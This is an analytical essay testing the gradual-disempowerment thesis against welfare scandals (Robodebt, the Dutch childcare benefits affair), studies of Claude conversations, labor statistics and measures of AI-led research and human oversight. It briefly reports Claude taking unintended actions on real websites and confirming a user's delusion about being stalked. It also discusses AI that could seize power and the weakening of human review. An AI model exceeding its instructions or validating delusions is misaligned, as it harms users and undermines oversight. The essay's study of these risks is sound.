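The effects that researchers did find hardly help decide between the thesis and the ordinary-technology view, because both are consistent with a feed that shifts some opinions by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Stray and colleagues note that watching more Fox News has a modest effect on how people vote, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to pollute information.

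It also matters who is steering. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, who at the time was Elon Musk. Chan and colleagues describe two ways more agentic systems could disempower people collectively. All humans could lose power, or power could concentrate in the few who build and run the systems. X is much better evidence of the second than of the first, and newspaper owners had concentrated power of that sort long before feeds existed.

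### The argument that current systems reveal almost nothing

Comparing systems by degree assumes that narrow tools and general agents lie on a continuum. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023) argues against assuming this. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI about as broadly capable as a person, and alignment means getting its goals to match what people want. The post is about AI that suddenly seizes power, but its reasoning would apply to any forecast about general agents.

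Ruthenis suggests discussing the subject without the word "AI". The old worry was about systems that can understand the world and pursue goals in it as humans do, but with different values and far more processing power. The only known examples of anything similar are humans and some human groups. Language models, at least in 2023, didn't seem to plot or pursue hidden goals. Ruthenis concluded that they weren't the kind of system the worry was about, while optimists concluded that the worry was mistaken. Language models might be as bad a guide to AGI as the computer-controlled opponents in a video game from 2000 are to language models.

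According to the post, the same features that make current systems safe also limit what they can do. A laboratory that removes the limits will therefore remove the safety too, possibly through a change that looks minor. Its engineers might still believe their AI is safe because they once established that a different kind of system was.

If Ruthenis is right, benefit scandals and social media feeds are almost worthless as evidence about general agents, and so are the precedents that reassure skeptics. The hospital tool that missed two thirds of sepsis cases would no longer suggest that capable AI will spread slowly, and the regulation of trading algorithms would no longer suggest that institutions can manage agents.

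One commenter on the post agreed that the good behavior of ordinary chatbots is little evidence about much more powerful systems, but called "nearly no data" an overstatement, since researchers can learn a lot from careful experiments that deliberately produce dangerous behavior in current models. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate but mostly stood by it. Another commenter objected to the sharp line between AGI and everything else, and thought the useful question was how goal-directed a system has to be to reach a given level of ability.

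According to another reply, any argument by analogy requires the two things to share the mechanism that produces the outcome. This is a good test for present-day cases. A crude statistical score and a general agent share few mechanisms, so the score's errors aren't evidence that the agent will make similar ones. But an office that puts the burden of proof on families can do so with either system, so harms from that practice can carry over. The test also applies to Ruthenis's argument from humans to AGI, which requires a shared mechanism that would make an AI scheme as people do.

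In the replies, Ruthenis also said it would be significant evidence against the argument if a system built much like current language models regularly worked out new mathematics when a larger task required it, and stayed as safe as they were. A system that did the mathematics but was less safe would fit the argument, since Ruthenis had warned in the post that a language model with a few additions might no longer be a mere language model. But if such a system were developed from language models step by step, the earlier models would have been more informative about it than Ruthenis allowed.

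The disempowerment thesis also assumes much less than Ruthenis's scenario, since it doesn't require AI that plots or AI that is smarter than everyone. One commenter observed that automating the bottom 90% of the work behind an industry would transform the world even if the most elite workers remained irreplaceable. Ruthenis agreed, but replied that the post was about a different danger. Such automation is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, however, because most of the clerks and soldiers whose cooperation a state needs aren't elite researchers. Even if there is a sharp break on the way to superhuman AI, people could lose much of their leverage before that point.

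### The agents of 2026

The case for continuity is therefore strongest for today's agents. They work on many kinds of task, pursue a goal without being told how to reach it, and act on the results of their own earlier steps, so they have all four of Chan and colleagues' characteristics to a considerable degree. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

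A scoring model can't fail in this way because it only produces a number and takes no actions. If more capable agents are built and trained in broadly similar ways, a failure like this is much more likely to carry over to them than a bad fraud score is. Greater competence might also make the failure worse, since a more capable agent could do more before anyone noticed.

The cautions about selection and missing base rates also apply to a company's report about its own model. An agent that fills in a form it should have left alone has exceeded its instructions, but it hasn't replaced anyone or made a government less dependent on its citizens.

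Chan and colleagues describe how agents could have that larger effect. Separate organizations would each hand more of their central functions to agents, and none would see the collective risk as reason enough to hold back. They stress that this isn't inevitable and would result from human decisions. A welfare office that lets an agent handle appeals is making one of those decisions, even if the agent never makes a mistake. The agent's error rate would help show whether families are being treated correctly, but we would also need to know how many staff could still handle appeals themselves to judge whether the office could change course.

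## Being harmed and losing collective control

Whether an office can change course is a separate question from how much damage it does. A family that officials wrongly accuse of fraud suffers just as much in a country where voters can fix the office as in one where they can't. Yet people use the word "disempowerment" for at least four conditions:

- Being harmed means losing something of value, such as money, health, liberty or a good name.
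- Losing personal autonomy means that a person's beliefs, judgments or actions stop being really their own.
- Losing power to other people means that someone else now decides matters in which a person used to have a say.
- Humanity's loss of collective control means that people together can no longer change what large systems do, and that no smaller group of people has taken over the steering.

People can be harmed, lose personal control, or lose collective control without the other two happening. A pedestrian whose leg is broken by a driver has been harmed but has lost no power to the driver. Someone who lets a chatbot choose their friends has given up personal control but may be perfectly content. A village whose council hands planning decisions to a minister has lost collective control even if the minister decides well. The disempowerment thesis is about humanity's loss of collective control,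 so any other kind of case needs an argument to connect it to the thesis.

To judge whether the public still controls a system, it helps to ask whether people can find out what it is doing, object in a way that someone has to answer, reverse what it has done, and replace those responsible. The answers are matters of degree, and the time and money each step takes matter a good deal. The answers also become clear only when somebody tries these steps. A parliament may have the legal power to switch a system off, but if it hasn't used that power for twenty years, nobody knows whether the power still works.

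### Robodebt

The Australian government used an automated debt-collection system, popularly called Robodebt, from 2015 to 2019. It appears in collections of AI harms, including the AI Incident Database, but it used simple averaging, not machine learning. The program took a person's total pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with the income the person had reported when claiming benefits.

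Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no income. The total of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the full year. The program would infer that the student had hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits, and the student would have to prove otherwise. According to *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026), the department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten recipients had a stable income. Terry Carney is a legal scholar who ruled on these debts as a part-time member of the tribunal that reviewed them.

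The government had matched tax and benefit data before Robodebt. The judge Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that under the earlier system a compliance officer reviewed the most suspicious files and often asked the person and their employer for more information. Robodebt dropped that review and added a 10% "recovery fee" on the assumption that any overpayment was the recipient's fault.

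In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney gives a higher count of 526,000 people and 794,000 debts.

Kyrou reports that the department's own lawyers advised in December 2014, before the system began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to the summary of *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In March 2017 Carney ruled that it was unlawful, and The Canberra Times reports that he did so four more times that year. Between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114.

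These rulings had little effect because the tribunal's lower tier didn't publish its decisions. The department chose not to appeal, didn't mention the adverse rulings in later cases, and continued averaging. Kyrou quotes internal advice from May 2018 that a challenge would bring the method "squarely into the public arena". A month earlier, *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), a post on the public-law blog AUSPUBLAW, had pointed out that the agency still hadn't explained its legal reasoning to the Ombudsman or to parliamentary committees.

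The Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, could have started a thorough investigation without waiting for a lawsuit. AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond ‘quiet criticism’* (2023) argues that the office's passive approach left victims dependent on the courts. But in March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the office in 2017.

In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averages, and late that year the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. That was more than four and a half years after the pilot began, and two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling. A class action then secured A$112 million on top of refunds. The judge who approved the settlement thought the case could probably go ahead only because the law firm agreed to work without pay unless it won.

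Voters elected a new government in 2022, which set up the royal commission it had promised during the campaign. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Some of those payments will not begin until mid-2028.

The anti-corruption body found corrupt conduct by two of the six people it investigated, but not enough admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution. It cleared Scott Morrison, who had introduced the scheme as a minister and later became prime minister. For *'Grossly disappointing'*, Wilson and Brown interviewed a woman affected by the scheme. The government had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, and she was not surprised that nobody would face charges.

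### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software had a more complicated role in the Netherlands, where the tax office pays parents an allowance for childcare. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, traces much of the damage to a law from 2005. The government's legal advisers had recommended a clause letting officials make exceptions in cases of hardship. The cabinet refused, in effect because it wanted the benefits office to operate like a machine, and parliament passed the law without the clause.

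The office then applied an "all or nothing" rule. If a parent who had received €10,000 fell €200 short on their own contribution to the childcare bill, the office could reclaim the whole €10,000. If it suspected malice or gross negligence, the parent had to repay the full amount within 24 months, and could lose a car or a home. The office also stopped the allowances of all the parents at some childcare organizations it suspected of fraud, before investigating the parents individually.

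A self-learning model selected which applications officials should check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. So the software influenced who came under suspicion, while the law, the courts and the staff determined how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) puts the number of wrongly accused parents in the tens of thousands. A more exact figure is hard to give because about 20,000 parents may have received compensation wrongly, according to NL Times (2026). The government had assumed its records of letters were incomplete, so it decided to believe parents who said they had never received one.

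The correction took even longer than in Australia. Members of parliament raised the case of parents at one childcare organization in 2010 and 2011, but the general approach didn't change. In August 2013 officials warned their minister that full repayment was a very harsh penalty for parents who hadn't known the rules. The National Ombudsman published a critical report in August 2017, but it covered only 232 families, and the responsible minister thought the affair was isolated. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

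The inquiry published its report in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month (DutchNews, 2023). Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election that followed and led the next cabinet.

The press and parliament contributed to the harm as well as helping to expose it. In 2013 the media revealed that a Bulgarian gang was claiming Dutch benefits with fake addresses, and politicians responded by demanding a crackdown. The office received €25 million a year for extra checks and had to recoup it by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws later did much to expose the affair, but a second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that members of parliament and journalists had helped to drive the harsh policy. To that extent, the harm happened because the state was responding to public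 opinion.

### Two readings of a late correction

| Could people... | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Find out? | Yes, by late 2016, but the tribunal's rulings stayed private | Slowly: parliament repeatedly received late, incomplete or inaccurate information |
| Object? | Yes, and often successfully, but each ruling helped only one person | Yes, but the courts upheld the rule until October 2019 |
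| Reverse the decision? | Yes, from November 2019, with refunds | Yes, from October 2019, though compensation has been slow and disputed |
| Replace those responsible? | Voters changed the government in 2022, and nobody faced prosecution | The cabinet resigned in 2021, and voters returned the prime minister |

An optimist can point out that every row contains a yes. The Australian government withdrew the debts, and the Dutch courts abandoned a rule they had defended for years. Ordinary people without much money beat a national government, peacefully and through existing institutions. Some of those institutions also became stronger. The Australian government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 recommendations it counted in the royal commission's report. The new tribunal law requires the tribunal to publish its important decisions and tell ministers about systemic problems. Kyrou thinks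 the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017 if those rules had been in place.

A pessimist can reply that a society with strong control wouldn't have needed 431 adverse rulings. The department knew of the legal problem before it started, and the scheme ended only after a case reached a court it couldn't ignore. Governments may not have learned much from it. Carney describes a later Australian system that suspends the payments of job seekers who miss their obligations. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that it, too, was operating unlawfully, partly because nobody had programmed in a change to the law that gave officials discretion. In the Netherlands, the second inquiry warned that the scandal there could happen again tomorrow.

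The optimist is right that control existed, and the pessimist is right that it was weak, but neither has shown that AI weakened it. Human judges in the Netherlands upheld the rule for years, and human officials in Australia kept quiet about the rulings. If control was already this weak, the cases count against the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that present institutions are "fairly aligned".

Robodebt did resemble the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues fear in one respect. It removed compliance officers who might have listened to the student with the irregular income. Carney notes that the designers deliberately steered people to a website and away from public servants, even on the telephone. But tribunal members, lawyers, reporters and voters remained, and they eventually stopped the scheme. The case doesn't show what would have happened if software had replaced many of them as well.

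### Why known scandals have usually ended

The optimist's evidence is subject to selection bias. A scandal becomes known because a court, a reporter or an inquiry caught it, so a list of famous scandals will consist mostly of cases in which some check worked. Suppose 100 government programs make serious mistakes, institutions expose and correct 20 of them, and nobody notices the other 80. All 20 known mistakes would have been corrected, but the true correction rate would be 20%.

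Carney describes how, from 2004 to 2020, Australia's welfare agency unintentionally misallocated earnings that fell across two payment periods, so people could be paid slightly too much or too little. The error went undetected for 16 years, more than three times as long as Robodebt lasted, probably in part because it was small. We know about it only because someone eventually found it.

Selection also distorts the pessimist's evidence, which is how long correction took. An office that notices a bad rule in its second week and quietly drops it doesn't cause a scandal, so the fastest corrections are missing from the record. The slowest are missing too, because a mistake that began in 2022 and will take 15 years to discover isn't in the record yet. The known scandals show that correction is possible and can take years, but nobody can use them to calculate how often or how quickly societies correct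 such mistakes.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Personal autonomy is easier to study at scale, and the largest study of it samples ordinary use, which avoids the problem of famous cases. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and another, Raymond Douglas, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

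The study defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the study mostly measures the potential for such distortion.

| Potential distortion | What it means | Example of a severe case | Severe cases |
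|---|---|---|---|
| Of reality | The conversation could lead the user to false beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Of value judgments | The user hands moral judgments to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Of actions | The user hands over decisions that involve personal values | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to the AI | About 1 in 6,000 |

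In one cluster of conversations, Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof that a network of people was stalking the user. In another, users repeatedly asked for the exact words of romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. Some users who had sent Claude's messages returned to express regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that a distortion of reality had actually occurred in 0.048% of conversations, and a distortion of action in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, since many people never return to report what happened.

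The rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort users' perception of reality. The rate including moderate cases was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% in those about software development.

Claude itself rated the conversations. On a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient standard, since a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. So that agreement alone doesn't establish that the rates of severe cases are accurate.

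The study also found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This finding comes from a different set of conversations, in which users chose to give feedback. The rise coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to those models. Different kinds of people may have started giving feedback, or users may have grown to trust AI more and so brought it more personal problems.

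Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. A company that trains its models on such ratings could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also consider a less gloomy explanation, that people may have a robust desire to defer to others.

### What the conversations don't measure

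None of this measures collective control, because Sharma and colleagues define situational disempowerment by what happens to a person and set aside what the person is able to do. On their account, even a prisoner can be empowered by seeing the situation clearly and acting on their own values within it. A citizen who understands that the government no longer needs to listen, and who protests anyway, would also count as empowered. The four questions about control concern the abilities that this definition leaves out.

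People can also be harmed without losing collective control. Someone who lets Claude write every message to a romantic partner may have lost a good deal of autonomy, but can still vote, strike or sue. Even if many people do this, it needn't change what a society can do together. If their mistaken beliefs point in different directions, many will cancel out in an election, but not if one widely used model pushes millions of people the same way. A study of collective control would therefore need to measure the direction of the distortions, which a count of severe conversations doesn't show.

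Sharma and colleagues offer a possible link between individual harm and the loss of collective control. They expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If those teams produce work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, and still win because they are faster or cheaper, important work could drift away from what people want. The researchers also give the example of someone who cares about a forest but is short of time, and asks an AI to draft a public comment that misstates their view. One such comment harms only the person who sent it, but if most of the comments on a planning decision were like it, officials could no longer find out what the public thinks.

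That route is plausible, but the study doesn't measure whether anyone is following it. Sharma and colleagues describe the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as a "more permanent, structural, and pervasive form of disempowerment" than the one they studied.

### Falling harm and falling control

According to the disempowerment thesis, institutions hand more work to software that performs well, so a society could lose control through a series of successes. Writers who use harm as a measure of lost control assume instead that harm rises as control is lost. The figures below describe an invented welfare office.

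| | Year 1 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims | 20 | 1 |
| Share of claims that software decides | 10% | 100% |
| Appeals each year | 4,000 | 200 |
| Staff who can decide a claim without the software | 900 | 15 |
| Time needed to return to human decisions | Weeks | Years |

Nobody in this office has to behave badly. With so few appeals, the finance ministry reasonably asks why the tribunal needs so many members. Reporters have few victims to interview. Experienced staff retire, and the office has no reason to train replacements. Then the government tightens the definition of disability, and most citizens dislike the result. They can find out about the change and object, but the institutions that would have taken up their objections have shrunk, and the office would need years before it could process claims under another system. Wrong decisions might not increase,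 because the software would be applying the new rule correctly.

Australia lost a safeguard before people knew they needed it. The Administrative Review Council monitored how the federal government made decisions about individuals. The 2015–16 budget ended its funding and also introduced Robodebt. Kyrou thinks a working council would probably have publicly recommended stopping the scheme once the tribunal began to rule against it. AI had nothing to do with the council's closure, but the case shows that control can weaken while no failure is visible.

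This argument can easily become unfalsifiable, with both rising and falling harm taken as support for the thesis. A more defensible version claims only that a falling failure rate favors neither side and can't reassure anyone about control, since the ordinary-technology view also predicts better software. Reliable automation often leaves control where it was. Automatic elevators replaced human operators and rarely fail, and building owners are still in charge of them. A defender of the thesis has to show that the staff, the appeals and the ability to reverse course are disappearing, and can't infer this from how well the software works.

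### Harms as parts of the catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which is sudden, with an accumulative one, in which many lesser harms weaken political and economic systems until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. According to *Why do we need social singularity?*, these harms include manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. On this view, present harms such as Robodebt would be part of the catastrophe, so nobody would need to show that they predict it.

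This account is the strongest reply to the distinction between harm and control. It also makes scale matter again, since a larger scandal would add more to the total harm. But it holds only if harm lasts long enough to accumulate, damage in one area makes other areas less able to recover, and the total reaches a point beyond which society can't repair itself.

A small invented model shows how much depends on repair. Suppose that AI adds *h* units of social damage each year and that society repairs a fixed share *r* of all the damage outstanding. The total stops growing when repair equals new damage:

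total damage = *h* / *r*

With 9 new units a year and 20% repaired, the total settles at 45 and stays there. Harm continues forever, but it never accumulates beyond that level. Now suppose that damage also weakens the institutions that do the repairing, so that the share repaired falls by 0.1 percentage points for every unit outstanding. Annual repair is then

total damage × (0.2 − 0.001 × total damage)

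which can never exceed 10 units. With 9 new units a year, the total still settles, at about 68. With 11 it never settles, because repair can't keep up. Early on, the two societies would look much the same and have similar scandals. Kasirzadeh's account is therefore coherent, and a slow accumulation really could pass a point of no return without an obvious warning. But a list of harms can't show which society we live in, because the answer depends on how much gets repaired and whether the repair is weakening.

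The welfare scandals offer some evidence that harm lasts and that refunds can't repair all of it. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), courts had removed 3,104 children from families caught up in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Another DutchNews article from the same month puts the number at over 1,600, and neither figure shows how many removals the scandal caused. Of 722 families that had asked for help, 30 had obtained longer visits, and in 23 cases the children had returned home.

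There is much less evidence that damage spreads and makes repair harder. A scandal may destroy trust, but these two also led to inquiries, resignations and, in Australia, a stronger tribunal. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kasirzadeh's account leaves out such corrective reactions. Neither scandal shows where the point of no return might be.

Even if all of Kasirzadeh's premises held, they would support a somewhat different forecast from the one Kulveit and colleagues make. The accumulative account ends with systems breaking down, while Kulveit and colleagues describe systems that may run extremely well without needing people. A series of botched welfare programs would bring a breakdown closer but, like any bad tool, might delay the replacement of staff.

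### Power passing to a few people

Another objection is that the thesis conflates two kinds of lost power. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has studied how small groups could use AI to seize power, thinks the convincing versions of the scenario depend either on AI systems not doing what their developers want or on power becoming concentrated in a few people. He finds it hard to see how the heads of governments and leading AI companies could lose control of AI that does what it should. People could also keep their economic influence by owning capital and having AI invest it for them.

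Jan Kulveit rejects both halves of this. Kulveit expects the AI systems of a ministry or company to serve the institution's interests, which are not the same as the wishes of whoever nominally runs it. British monarchs, for example, once had a great deal of say over customs duties and could spend the proceeds, but little of that role remains beyond the name of the tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. A president whose government ran on AI might similarly approve whatever the system proposed. If the AI served the president personally instead, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

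Davidson asks why the people at the top wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. The example of the monarchy also helps Kulveit less than it seems to, because English kings lost power through open conflict rather than gradual, little-noticed administrative change. Charles I lost a civil war and was beheaded, and James II lost the throne in a revolution.

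They also disagree about ownership. Kulveit argues that people who live on investments or state payments depend heavily on the state to protect their property. Davidson replies that property already depends completely on the state. Both are right, but losing property would do more harm if nobody needed people's labor, because someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage.

Given this dispute, it seems useful to ask the four questions about control twice, once about the public and once about the people in charge. If ministers can reverse a decision but the public can't make them do so, power has passed to other people. If even the ministers can't reverse it, the case is much closer to what Kulveit fears.

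In the Dutch welfare scandal, several ministers testified under oath that they hadn't known how the benefits office was treating parents. In the Australian one, the head of the department never learned of the tribunal's adverse rulings. Both institutions pursued savings in ways that some of their nominal leaders apparently didn't understand, which is the kind of drift that Kulveit describes, and it happened without advanced AI. But those leaders had an obvious motive to plead ignorance. And when the two governments decided to abandon their rules, officials complied, so the leaders could still change what their institutions did once they chose to.

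## Which present trends are leading indicators

The Australian and Dutch governments found out how much control they still had only when they tried to use it, years after the damage began. Finding out sooner requires measuring something in the meantime. Economists have the same problem with recessions, and they sort their statistics by timing. A leading indicator changes before the economy does. For example, builders apply for fewer permits months before they lay people off. A coincident indicator, such as industrial production, changes along with the economy, and a lagging indicator, such as the average length of unemployment, changes afterward.

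Economists trust building permits because they can compare them with many past recessions. Gradual disempowerment has never happened, so no trend has a record of preceding it. Calling a trend a leading indicator of disempowerment is therefore a claim about causes, and a trend should pass four tests before anyone accepts the claim:

- It belongs to the process that the thesis describes, in which institutions come to need people less and people lose influence as a result.
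- It moves early, while people could still change course.
- It would look different under the ordinary-technology view, so that its likelihood ratio isn't close to 1.
- It measures more than adoption, meaning how many people or organizations use AI.

A trend can count against the ordinary-technology view without being evidence of disempowerment. That view predicts slow adoption, so very rapid adoption would count against it, but would leave open whether anyone was losing control.

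### The adoption objection

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for each system they worry about. For the economy, they would look beyond labor's share of income and track AI's share of output, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest the proportion of widely consumed content that AI produces and the depth of people's relationships with AI. For politics, they suggest the complexity of legislation (a rough guide to whether people can still understand it), AI's role in policy and legal proceedings, and whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

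Many of these metrics measure how much AI is doing, which doesn't establish that people can do less. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposals don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone has AI write all their code, for example, they may just be getting more done. Kulveit and colleagues list this difficulty as an open research question. They also leave open what level of any metric should prompt action, as EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* points out.

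An adoption survey would record the same figure for two tax offices where AI drafts 80% of the letters. But officials in one office might read the drafts, rewrite many of them and be able to manage without the software, while officials in the other sign whatever appears on the screen.

The post's remedies involve learning more about the people using the AI, for example by interviewing them or asking them directly whether they feel disempowered. Self-reports are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that the people whose use of AI was most automated were also the most optimistic about their work. They may be right, but someone who had contentedly handed over every important judgment might give the same answers.

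Another remedy is to test whether people can predict what a system will do. In the post's example, an artist with a particular picture in mind needs control to make it, whereas prompting an image generator and choosing among the results is closer to curating. The post also notes that formal measures of power count the outcomes a person could bring about, even if the person can't predict which action leads to which outcome. By that standard, someone with a remote control for the whole universe would be enormously powerful even without knowing what any of the buttons did.

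The most practical suggestion is to send human reviewers cases that they should reject and see whether they do.

### Wages, young workers and taxes

Labor's share of income is the portion of an economy's output that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. It is close to the center of the disempowerment thesis, because people who work for wages have money to spend and labor they can withhold. Kulveit and colleagues put the historical share at about 60%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which uses a narrower definition covering most private business, put it at about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947.

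The record low in labor's share of American income is weaker evidence of future disempowerment than it sounds. The share had been falling since about 2000, long before language models, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. Total wages fall noticeably only after many firms have already replaced people, so the share is closer to a coincident indicator than a leading one. It can also understate workers' losses, since huge pay packages for a few AI researchers count as labor income.

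Hiring should react sooner than existing jobs, because a firm can stop recruiting trainees without dismissing anyone. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25. In the occupations most exposed to AI, their employment had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work since generative AI became widespread. There was no such fall among more experienced workers in the same occupations. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI tends to do the work itself, so the study measures more than how widely AI is used.

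The economists adjusted for shocks that hit whole firms, but this may not fully account for technology companies hiring heavily during the pandemic and then cutting back as interest rates rose, since juniors may have suffered most within each firm. The ordinary-technology view also expects massive job losses in particular occupations, so the decline in junior employment would separate the two views better if it spread to many occupations and lasted through a hiring boom. The decline also matters for human control in a way that unemployment figures don't measure, because a ministry that stops hiring trainees now will have few experienced officials in fifteen years.

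States' dependence on taxes from work is even more directly relevant to the thesis. Individual income and payroll taxes made up more than four fifths of US federal revenue in fiscal year 2025, although the income tax also applies to dividends and capital gains. By this measure, the federal government still depends heavily on people having jobs.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that states living on AI revenue, like states living on oil, lose their incentive to look after citizens. It says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich countries whose citizens receive generous benefits but have little say in government. Their situation looks more like relative disempowerment than absolute. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests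 that the source of a state's revenue doesn't alone determine how it treats its citizens.

The paper proposes taxing tokens, the units of text that AI models process, before governments lose the incentive to act. Such a tax could protect people's incomes, but it would also make the state more dependent on AI, so a policy meant to help would make the indicator worse. Ordinary tax changes can also move the indicator, and it will probably give a late warning, because wage tax revenue falls only after wages do.

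### Adoption and automated AI research

Business adoption is easy to track. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily.

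Usage figures fail the adoption test by definition, though they are useful as denominators for rates of harm. How fast they rise is also some evidence about the ordinary-technology view. But they don't distinguish an employee who asks a chatbot to polish an email from one who lets it decide whom to dismiss.

The share of AI research that AI leads is a more informative figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index of how far Claude has automated the company's research and development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. One copy of Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and another rated how automated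 it was, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, which helps explain how the share Claude led could grow so quickly. If many tasks were already just below the line between collaborating and leading, a modest improvement could have moved them all over it at once, so the increase doesn't mean that Claude's contribution grew 26-fold.

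The trend is early, and it distinguishes the two views better than most, since Narayanan and Kapoor name AI that automates AI research as a likely way for their view to be proved wrong. It also measures who directs the work, not just how widely AI is adopted. Its biggest weakness is that Anthropic's own models did the rating. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which would help. The company also expects the numbers to change if laboratories agreed to slow down, so a fall might reflect a policy decision rather than a limit of the technology.

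The link between AI R&D automation and disempowerment is less direct, because one AI company isn't a government or an economy, and AI that improves itself rapidly could also lead to a sudden loss of control. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics because such automation could strengthen or weaken human oversight. Researchers who no longer write code might have more time to supervise, or companies might employ fewer researchers, leaving decisions about dangerous systems to a handful of people with few checks on them.

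The paper defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. A rise in AI-led research widens this gap only if supervision fails to keep up, so interpreting the 26% figure also requires a measure of supervision.

### Testing the people who review AI

Supervision is becoming a larger part of many jobs. EconoTimes describes an MIT working group's study of more than 20 companies, in which workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less running processes by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that people would move into supervisory work, but Kulveit and colleagues could see this as a stage before the supervisors are replaced too. It therefore matters more whether supervisors really control the systems than how much time they spend supervising.

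Benjamin Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Time is the easiest to measure, since office software already records it. A reviewer who has to approve 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, however good the recommendations are.

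Override rates are harder to interpret because they fall both when the AI improves and when reviewers stop paying attention. In this invented example, reviewers never overrule a correct recommendation.

| | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share that reviewers catch | Override rate | Planted errors caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 80% | 8% | 40 |
| Year 5, if the AI has improved | 20 | 80% | 1.6% | 40 |
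| Year 5, if reviewers have stopped looking | 100 | 16% | 1.6% | 8 |

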